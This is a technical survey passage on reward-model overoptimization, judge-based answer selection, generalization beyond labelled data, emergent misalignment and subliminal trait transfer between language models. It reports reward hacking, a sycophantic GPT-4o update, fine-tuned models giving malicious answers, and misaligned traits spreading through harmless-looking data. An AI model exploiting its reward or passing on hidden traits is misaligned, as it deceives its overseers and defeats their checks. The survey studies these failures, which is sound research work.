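The best-of-k curve has the form of the curved Gaussian model, but the reinforcement learning curve does not, even though the model's tilted policy is supposed to be the ideal result of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gain disappears at 2.7 times the distance of the peak, while the model predicts twice. Gao and colleagues also found a higher peak with reinforcement learning than with best-of-k, whereas at c = 0.5 the model gives a peak of 0.50 for the tilted policy and 0.66 for best-of-k. The model therefore explains why a peak exists better than it explains the exact curves.

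Gao and colleagues chose their formulas after trying several, which makes a good fit less impressive, but they made one advance prediction. They chose the best-of-k formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* interprets the two coefficients in a way that matches the two Gaussian models. It attributes the shortfall in A to noise in the learned reward, and shows that independent Gaussian noise alone could never make the true reward fall. It attributes B mainly to errors on outputs unlike the training data. B shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, but a larger policy reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

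In their experiments, a KL penalty was no better than stopping early. It raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. The curved model is consistent with this, because its penalty only determines D. The divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-k for the same improvement. Lambert puts the difference at about ten times in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback.

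*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in true reward in DPO and similar methods. Itused GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. For best-of-k and similar methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Under those conditions, a developer who can measure the true reward and sees it start to fall has no reason to expect it to rise again.

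Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply. A policy can't gain more than the square-root ceiling allows, and M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those. Together,

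gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, moving from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the second limit by only 11%. With 300,000 comparisons, a divergence beyond about 13 nats can't add anything to the ceiling.

They tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-k and tilting. This strongly supports the shape of the curve, but the formula levels off and never declines. It describes the best result a given amount of data can achieve, and a policy optimised too strongly against its reward model can do worse.

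In all these experiments, one model supplies the ground truth for another, so they leave out errors in the ground truth itself, such as those made by labellers who prefer answers that merely look right. This kind of error contributed to a real product failure. As Lambert recounts, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that praised almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Its training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other rewards. The update did well on benchmarks, and test users preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide the release measured sycophancy.

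### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In the Gaussian models, reaching a large learned reward requires a large KL divergence, so limiting the divergence also limits the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection fails if the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

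Suppose the error exceeds a level h with probability h⁻³. Consider a policy that copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise produces an output whose error exceeds 1,000. Such outputs have a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, and their average error is 1,500. The change therefore raises the average learned reward by about 15. Its cost is roughly

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻⁹) − 0.01 = 0.15 nats.

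The policy can achieve the same gain with a smaller KL divergence by producing larger reward errors less often. If one output in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average learned reward again rises by 15, but the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the learned reward were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 112 nats.

The true reward hardly changes in either case, because the policy is almost identical to the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high learned reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. The tilting formula also fails, since its normalizing constant Z is infinite at every temperature. Training need not find these policies, and Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that learned reward and divergence would both grow.

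One remedy is to bound the reward, although this discards information if the true reward has rare extremes, as trading profits do. Another is to penalize the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, and for the two policies above it is about 100,000 and 100 million. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that plan with learned rewards, cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that a χ² penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't.

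Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models gave close to Gaussian scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of random token sequences were also close to Gaussian for the Pythia model, but the Starling result was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the base policy and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, but it found no sign of the catastrophic case.

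Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper bound. Without independence, light tails are not reassuring. The rewards Kwa and colleagues measured had light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true reward explains this, but they note other possibilities, such as heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. The curved model has such dependence. Its learned reward is exactly Gaussian, but the feature that inflates it also lowers the true reward. Checking the tails of a reward model's scores therefore can't rule out ordinary overoptimization.

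### A judge that chooses among answers

Developers often keep the policy fixed and have a second model, the judge, choose among several of the policy's answers. Halder and Pehlevan solve a mathematical model of this process in which the number of answers and the strictness of the choice can vary.

The student is a linear regression trained on the teacher's noisy labels, and it keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors instead of a single one. For a new input, it draws k candidate answers from a Gaussian with mean m and variance s². The judge uses its own weight vector to compute an answer g, and gives each candidate y the score −(y − g)². The system returns one of the candidates with probability proportional to exp(score/β), where β is the temperature. At β = 0 it returns the highest-scoring candidate, which is best-of-k, and at very high β the choice doesn't depend on the judge's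 scores. The error is the squared distance between the returned answer and the teacher's answer. Deterministic equivalents give m and s² when there are more training examples than dimensions and little label noise.

With unlimited candidates, this procedure becomes a reward-tilted policy, and the error follows from multiplying two Gaussian curves. Write t = β/(2s²). The returned answers have mean (tm + g)/(1 + t) and variance s²t/(1 + t). If the student is right on average and the judge's answer is off by b·s, then

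error/s² = t/(1 + t) + b²/(1 + t)².

Strict selection removes the student's remaining randomness (the first term) but copies the judge's mistake (the second term). The best temperature is zero if b² is below 1/2, and t = 2b² − 1 otherwise. In the latter case, the error is 1 − 1/(4b²), in units where a random candidate has an error of 1.

| Judge's offset b | Error at temperature 0 | Best temperature, in units of s² | Error at best temperature |
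|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 9 | 34 | 0.97 |

When a judge is off by two standard deviations, following it strictly quadruples the error, but following it loosely reduces the error slightly. The same formula holds when averaged over inputs, with b² replaced by its average, which is proportional to the squared distance between the judge's vector and the teacher's.

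### The best number of candidates

The benefit and harm of selection grow at different rates as the number of candidates, k, increases. In Halder and Pehlevan's high-temperature expansion of the error, the leading benefit is proportional to 1 − 1/k and the leading harm to (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k). Two candidates therefore provide half of the maximum leading benefit and none of the leading harm, which is why a few candidates can help when many don't.

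At a high temperature, more candidates always reduce the error if b² is below roughly t/3 − 1. For a worse judge there is a best finite number. Lowering the temperature shrinks the range of judges for which more is always better. At temperature zero, their formula for large k becomes

error/s² ≈ b² + (½ − b²)·2π·exp(b²)/k²,

for a student that is right on average. The dividing line is again b² = 1/2. A better judge brings the error down to b², while with a worse one the error first drops below b² and then climbs back towards it. For a judge with b = 1, the error is 1 with one candidate, 0.77 with two, 0.79 with three and 0.86 with five, and it returns to 1 as k grows. The best number is two.

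The expansion holds for any distribution of answers, not just Gaussian ones. The first-order effect of selection depends on the covariance between the score and the error, and the second-order effect depends on whether answers with extreme scores tend to be bad. The curved reward model fits this pattern exactly. With unlimited samples and D = 1/β, its first-order term is D and its second-order term is −cD². *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies the same soft selection rule and bounds the gain in true reward when the score is imperfect.

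### Perfect judges and useful ones

With strict selection by a perfect judge, the error falls as 1/k² because the chance that one candidate lands within a small distance of the right answer is proportional to that distance. The closest of k candidates is therefore typically about 1/k away, and the error is the square of this. The exact result for large k is

error = (πs²/k²)·exp((m − y\*)²/s²),

where y\* is the teacher's answer. The exponential is the price of a student that rarely comes near the truth. If its average answer is off by two standard deviations, it needs 7.4 times as many candidates for the same error.

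In this regime, extra candidates can be a better use of computing power than extra training data, because more data doesn't remove the noise in the student's answers. The advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier. It also comes partly from the setup's use of numerical answers, which can be averaged, unlike written arguments. When the student is right on average, averaging its k answers gives an error of s²/k without a judge.

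At any temperature above zero, however, the best judge is not the teacher. The student's prior pulls its answers towards zero, so m is too small. The returned answers have mean (tm + g)/(1 + t), and this equals the teacher's answer only if

g = y\* + t·(y\* − m).

The judge should overshoot to cancel the student's bias. If the student's answers are 10% too low and t = 3, the best judge overshoots by 30%. With k candidates and a high temperature, the overshoot should be larger by a factor of k/(k − 2). A judge's usefulness therefore depends on the student's typical mistakes as well as the judge's own accuracy. Halder and Pehlevan suggest training a classifier to find a language model's systematic weaknesses and decide which questions to send to the judge, but they haven't tried it.

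### Tests on grade-school mathematics

Halder and Pehlevan tested their predictions on GSM8K with small open models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, gemma-3-4b-it and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each model wrote several solutions to every problem. One judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, gave each solution a score from 0 to 10. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained to check every step of a solution. They measured error as the share of wrong final answers.

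When Mistral judged Llama's solutions, the error was lowest at an intermediate number of candidates and an intermediate temperature. A more detailed prompt for the judge lowered the best temperature but barely changed the best number of candidates, as in the solvable model for some judges. Using Mistral to select solutions improved Llama's accuracy by only one percentage point, whereas using the step-checking judge raised it from 77% to 87%. With that judge, the error fell almost steadily as candidates were added.

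Halder and Pehlevan call this agreement qualitative. They did not measure a judge's offset b and predict the best temperature from it. Their simulations of the regression model mostly use 10 dimensions and 10,000 examples, far from the high-dimensional regime, but the formulas still match the results well.

The test of the 1/k² law is the weakest. With the step-checking judge, the error did follow a power law, but with an exponent other than 2. In the general theory, the error falls as k^(−2/(1+q)) if the density of candidates near the right answer falls to zero as the q-th power of the distance, and a positive q fits the data. But q was fitted afterwards, and distance from the right answer has no clear meaning when answers are either right or wrong. Differences in difficulty between problems could also produce a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ per attempt, a perfect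 judge fails only when all k attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)^k. This probability falls exponentially with k for each problem, but its average over many problems can follow a power law if some of them are very hard.

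## Behaviour on inputs the supervisor never labelled

Even a supervisor who makes no mistakes labels only some inputs. On the others, the student's behaviour depends on its starting weights and on how much training on the labelled inputs changes its outputs there. Both effects can be calculated exactly for a linear student.

### Directions that training leaves unchanged

Let the student output w·x and start from weights w₀.

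1. The loss on an example depends on the weights only through the output w·x. Its gradient is therefore a number, the slope of the loss at that output, multiplied by the input x.
2. Every step of gradient descent adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. After any number of steps, w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ for some numbers c₁ to cₙ.
3. If an input v is at right angles to all the training inputs, the added terms contribute nothing to w·v. The student's output on v is still w₀·v.

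A typical new input has one part inside the space spanned by the training inputs and one part outside it. Training changes only the response to the part inside, whatever the labels, the step size or the length of training.

In a small example, each input has three numbers. The first is what the supervisor cares about. In training, the second is a cue that always equals the first, and the third is always zero, so every training input is a multiple of (1, 1, 0). The true weights are (2, 0, 1), and the training labels are correct. Student A starts with weights (0, 0, −1) and student B with (1, −1, 1). Training adds (1, 1, 0) to both, so A ends at (1, 1, −1) and B at (2, 0, 1).

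| Input | Correct output | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), as in training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 0), cue reversed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1), new feature | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1), both | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The two students give the same outputs on every training input at every step, so no test on inputs of that kind can distinguish them. B is right on all inputs only because of its starting weights.

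Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, survey cases in which gradient methods with a suitable start return the perfect fit with the smallest weights. For a linear student with squared error, that start is zero. From any other start, the student ends at the perfect fit closest to w₀, which for a fine-tuned model means closest to the pretrained weights. With random inputs, no label noise and a sample ratio a below 1, the excess error is on average

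(1 − a)·|w₀ − w\*|².

At a = 0.5, half of the starting error remains. The double descent formula for missing signal is the case w₀ = 0.

Real inputs usually vary at least a little in every direction, but training is slow where they vary least. With squared error and plenty of data, the initial error along a direction of variance c shrinks as exp(−ct) over training time t. When the error along a direction of variance 1 has fallen by 99.995%, about 90% of the initial error remains along a direction of variance 0.01.

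Some common training choices change the weights even in directions that the labelled inputs don't span. A ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero in every direction, so it gradually erases what pretraining put in those directions. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and its first step moves all weights with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. After one such step on the input (2, 1, 0), the output on (1, −2, 0) changes, although the two inputs are at right angles.

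In a neural network, a small gradient step on input x′ changes the output on x in proportion to a kernel K(x, x′), the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs. For the linear student, K is x·x′. In a language model, K can be large even for two texts that have nothing obvious in common.

### Shifted input distributions

Under covariate shift, the inputs change after training but the correct rule stays the same. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the exact error for linear regression without a ridge penalty and with more examples than dimensions:

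error = τ²·d/(n − d − 1) × average of r/c.

Here c is the variance of the training inputs along one of their principal directions, r is the variance of the new inputs along the same direction, and τ² is the variance of the label noise. Without a shift, the average is 1.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the directions have variance 1 in training and the rest have variance 0.01. If the new inputs have the same total variance but spread it evenly across all directions, the error is 9.8 times as large. If they put it all in the well-covered tenth, the error is about nine times smaller. A shift therefore does harm when it moves variance into directions that varied little in training. As c approaches zero, r/c grows without limit. When c is zero, training does not change the student along that direction, so more examples do not help.

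The results on model size come from random-feature models, which train only the last layer. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that without ridge regularization, once there are more features than examples, adding features never increases the error on shifted inputs. If training and test inputs have the same total variance, adding features also never widens the gap in error between a harder shift and an easier one. As the number of features varies, the shifted error is a linear function of the unshifted error, with a slope of at least 1 for harmful shifts and at most 1 for helpful ones.

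Experimenters had already seen such lines in image classifiers. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite a finding by Recht and colleagues that one extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, tends to come with 1.7 extra points on a shifted version. In data from ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the slope was above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images whose labels people agreed on. The theory correctly predicts the shape and the direction of the slopes, but not the value 1.7.

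The best ridge penalty can also depend on the shift. If a developer chooses the penalty using held-out data from the training distribution, the error after a severe shift can still rise and then fall as the model grows. In the calculations, choosing the penalty on shifted data removes this peak. In the limit of very many features, both methods give the same penalty, provided the total variance hasn't changed.

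### Cues that stop working

A spurious feature predicts the label in training but isn't part of the correct rule, like a blue background in photographs of boats. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) split each input into a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which is correlated with the core. They measure the student's reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core with an unrelated one and calculating how strongly the output still correlates with the original label.

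The student's reliance on the cue is zero on average without a ridge penalty, provided there are more examples than input dimensions, and positive with one. For example, each input might contain one core number and one cue, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, while the label depends only on the core, with weight 1. The sum of core and cue varies a lot and their difference varies little, so the penalty mostly shrinks the student's weight on the difference, which it needs to distinguish the core from the cue. At a renormalized ridge κ of 0.1, the average student puts a weight of 0.725 on the core and 0.225 on the cue.

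| Correlation of core and cue in new inputs | Squared error of the average student |
|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0.13 |
| −0.9 | 0.24 |

An ordinary test would show an error of 1.5% of the label's variance, but the error is 16 times as large when the cue reverses. If the correlation in training were exactly 1, the difference would be a direction that training leaves unchanged, as for student A.

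Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data doesn't remove the student's reliance on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. The cue helps on inputs like those in training. Their bounds also suggest that reliance is greater when a few strong patterns dominate the spurious part of the input. In photographs of boats and trucks, making the background patterns more equal in strength reduced the student's reliance on the background.

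A random-feature model with many more features than examples relies on the cue even without a penalty, because its nonlinearity acts like an added ridge penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer neural networks on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and the networks still relied significantly on the cue with almost no penalty. This is consistent with the benefit of size under covariate shift, because the added ridge penalty depends on the shape of the nonlinearity and the number of examples, and widening an already very wide model doesn't increase it.

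### Emergent misalignment

In these models, narrow training data leave behaviour elsewhere uncorrected, whereas in emergent misalignment they change it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the dataset had 6,000 examples and that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

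Later work found the effect in models trained on bad medical advice, on risky financial advice or with reinforcement learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training early often avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

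### Predictions from the model before fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect can be predicted before fine-tuning. They recorded a model's internal activations on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 other prompts, fine-tuned it, and had another model score how evil its answers were. Prompts whose activations were closer to the fine-tuning average tended to get answers that scored as more evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

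That figure overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. It uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer of each model, and the scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings. In three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may have left more room for evil answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. They note that the starting model can't explain everything, because different datasets produce different patterns of misalignment in the same model.

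Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with an instruction describing a reckless speaker and once with an instruction describing a cautious speaker. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the extracted directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

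This is good evidence that the structure existed beforehand, but the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have blocked learning from the bad data altogether. In Nadaf's runs, models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave no more misaligned answers than those fine-tuned on the security-course version, so the runs didn't reproduce the original difference at this scale.

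The evidence conflicts on whether one direction underlies all cases of misalignment. Li and colleagues compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in models fine-tuned on different data. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Switching the training data between advice and code formats while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

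*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) addresses why a model trained to misbehave on a narrow task also misbehaves elsewhere. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task if training includes a KL penalty, but the general solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations. This resembles the way the linear student settles on the closest perfect fit, although nobody has derived one result from the other.

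### No exactly solved model

No one appears to have published an exactly solved teacher-student model of emergent misalignment. The distance measure and the regressions predict measured scores, but researchers fitted them to data instead of deriving them. The accounts that start from equations have so far been compared only with trends.

A linear student on fixed features produces something similar. If all training inputs point in nearly the same direction and training changes the output there by Δ, the output on another input of equal length changes by Δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Training on narrow data therefore has broad effects that fade with distance, as Li and colleagues observed, though they tested the ranking and not whether the change is proportional to the cosine. The formula also implies that the change elsewhere happens alongside the change on the narrow task,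 whereas Schreiber and Goldstein saw it come later.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, come closest to a solvable account. They assume that the kernel K stays roughly stable and derive how one small training step changes S, the probability of an aligned answer. In the simplest case, with one-token answers and a kernel that treats all tokens alike, the change is

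η·S(1 − S)·[p·π⁺ − p·π⁻ − S|π⁺|² + (1 − S)|π⁻|²],

where η is the step size, p is the distribution of training answers, and π⁺ and π⁻ are the model's distributions over aligned and misaligned answers. The first two terms in the bracket are the pull of the training data. The last two pull the model back from whichever state it is in, and more strongly if its answers in that state are all alike. The factor S(1 − S) is 25 times larger at S = 0.5 than at S = 0.99, so a well-aligned model changes slowly at first and then faster.

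In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned safety from narrow, repetitive data lost it faster in later fine-tuning. Models that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again sooner if the first exposure had been longer. They call these results consistency evidence because they can't measure the equation's terms in a language model. They also found that a few steps of benign training removed emergent misalignment, but in the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage*, similarly fast recovery came largely from differences in response length. More fundamentally, the equation doesn't predict how far training on code affects answers about other subjects, because that depends on the kernel, which the equation takes as given.

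Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study how fine-tuning can damage safety even if it starts at right angles to the weight directions that matter for safety. For the linear student, the gradient never leaves the span of the training inputs. In a network, the gradient turns as the weights change, so movement into the sensitive directions can initially grow as t², where t is training time. The damage grows as the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as t⁴, and doubling a short training run would multiply this minimum damage by 16.

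Springer and colleagues' experiments didn't test the fourth power. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much the resulting weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, the method Zhang and colleagues used, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They also measured harm by compliance with 520 openly harmful requests, which doesn't show whether a model would misbehave when asked about something innocuous.

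## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that have no apparent connection with it. As in distillation, the model that supplies the training data is called the "teacher". The effect differs from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025 and offered a short theorem to explain it. Other researchers have since tested the theorem's main condition, that both models start from the same weights, on real language models.

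Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. An instruction tells a model that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction. They then ask it for its favourite animal.

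*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeats this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on an unbiased copy's numbers. No number in these lists is wrong, unlike the labels that pass a supervisor's errors on to a student. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, so a developer can't rule it out by checking that the training data look harmless.

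### A step towards the teacher

The theorem applies to any network whose outputs change smoothly with its weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, evaluated at the shared starting weights on the student's training inputs.

1. Training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the student's inputs shift by about JΔ.
2. The student still gives the original outputs, so it misses its targets by JΔ. One gradient step on the squared error changes its weights by δ = η·JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size.
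3. The inner product of the two changes is Δ·δ = η·|JΔ|², which is never negative.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it is trained on. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step of size ε on some loss, the student's step changes that loss by about −(η/ε)·|JΔ|², so the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without training on it.

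The argument also works for sampled text. On average over the samples, |JΔ|² becomes the variance of the shift in the teacher's logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), and a variance can't be negative either. But filtering weakens the guarantee because the remaining answers no longer follow the teacher's probabilities.

A student with different starting weights has its own derivatives J′, and its outputs differ from the teacher's by g before the teacher changes. The inner product is then η·(J′Δ)·(JΔ + g), which can be positive or negative.

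Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the theorem is local. It covers the student's first step when the teacher has moved only a little, and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. It also fixes the sign of the inner product but not its size, which can be zero. In the usual experiment, an instruction changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights, so Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The theorem is closer to experiments in which fine-tuning gives the teacher its preference.

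### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also built a toy version with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network has one output for each digit and a few extra outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, sees only images of random noise, and learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs. Afterwards it classifies real digits far better than chance.

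Li and colleagues explain this with a chain of two kernels. One describes how the teacher's training on digits changes its extra outputs on noise, and the other how the student's training on noise changes its classification of digits. A linear network shows how the chain works. Let the hidden layer be Ax, with a fixed vector u for the task output and fixed vectors v₁ to v_K for the extra outputs. To raise its task output on a digit x, the teacher adds ε·uxᵀ to A. After one step on a noise image x′, the student's task output on x has changed by

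ηε·(x·x′)²·[(u·v₁)² + … + (u·v_K)²].

Every factor that depends on the images or output vectors is a square, so the student's output moves in the same direction as the teacher's. If the student had its own random output vectors, the squares in the bracket would become products such as (u·v₁)(u′·v₁′), which are as likely to be negative as positive.

The general version of this argument predicts that traits transfer through the shared hidden layer, and only if the teacher and student start with the same weights. Li and colleagues confirmed both predictions in a network with one hidden layer.

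| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different start | 9.5% |
| Same start, hidden layer frozen | 8.4% |
| Same start, output layer frozen | 73.1% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Another prediction is that having too few extra outputs limits what can pass from teacher to student. Accuracy rose sharply with the number of extra outputs and levelled off between five and ten. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token, so this limit should rarely matter for language models.

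Li and colleagues' explanation of which inputs work best is less convincing. They argue that noise transfers most because it varies in every direction, and in their experiments it did beat real digits. But in the linear formula, a digit should overlap more with other digits than noise does, so any advantage of noise must build up over many inputs. In the Qwen model, random numbers gave a cat preference of 90.8%, random gibberish 63.1% and medical questions 34.3%. The low figure for medical questions fits the theory, but gibberish produced a weaker preference than numbers even though it seems at least as varied.

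Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the theorem's first-step effect persists in later steps. They trained 100 students with three extra outputs for roughly 300 steps each. At each step they compared the direction the student took with the direction that would most improve its digit classification. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. This slight agreement was enough to bring the students to an average accuracy of 55%. When the researchers removed the shared component from every step, accuracy fell to chance (10%), while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in the toy model, but using the removal as a defence requires knowing which trait to look for.

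Zhang and Chen tested how much of a teacher's altered behavior a student acquires from ordinary outputs alone. Their teacher classified digits and clothing, and they retrained it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the teacher's weights before this retraining and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. To first order, it can recover only the part of the teacher's change that affects those outputs, just as a linear student learns only within the span of its inputs. A network with four hidden units acquired the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, wider networks at lower rates, and convolutional networks hardly at all. Simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, reached 95%. All these students shared the teacher's starting weights, as the theorem requires, so meeting that condition doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect.

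Transfer does not always require closely matched starting weights, even with MNIST. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer depends instead on compatible output layers. The linear network suggests why. If there are at least as many independent extra outputs as hidden units, and enough noise images, matching the extra outputs determines A completely, whatever its starting values. A student that shares the teacher's u then classifies exactly as the teacher does.

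### Memorized facts in soft labels

The same kind of recovery can expose facts that a teacher has memorized. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random inputs with random labels, so there was no rule to learn. They then trained students on only part of the data, using soft labels (the teacher's probabilities for every class). The students still got many of the remaining labels right.

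For a linear classifier with two classes, counting equations explains the effect. A teacher in d dimensions can memorize up to about 2d random labels. Each soft label gives the student the teacher's exact weighted sum on one input, which is a linear equation for the teacher's d weights, and d independent equations are enough to solve for the weights. Suppose the teacher has memorized labels for 1,500 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, and the student receives soft labels for 1,200 of those inputs. The student recovers the teacher's weights exactly and can therefore reproduce the other 300 labels. Ordinary labels for the same 1,200 inputs would contain no information about the other 300.

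A student trained on a fraction ρ of the data recovers everything when the sample ratio a is between 1/ρ and 2. In simulations with 1,600 dimensions and ρ = 0.8, the limits were about 1.26 and 1.96, close to the predicted 1.25 and 2. The starting weights don't matter here because the equations have only one solution.

Behrens and Zdeborová also fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorize 6,000 random number sequences, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on soft labels for 80% of the sequences classified 65% of the rest correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. With soft labels for 20%, it still classified 21% of the rest correctly. The leak therefore occurs in a language model, but the student never fully recovered the teacher, and the thresholds for the linear classifier don't predict these percentages.

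The amount of information that leaks depends on the temperature used to compute the probabilities. A low temperature removes the leak by turning soft labels into ordinary ones, while a high temperature preserves information about the unlikely classes. Deleting the smallest probabilities made students worse on the held-out data. Withholding sensitive examples from a student may therefore not protect those examples if the teacher has memorized them and provides full probabilities.

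### Tests on Pythia and OLMo

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that models don't need to share starting weights for a trait to pass from one to another. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between language models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary, and Li and colleagues call it a strict prerequisite.

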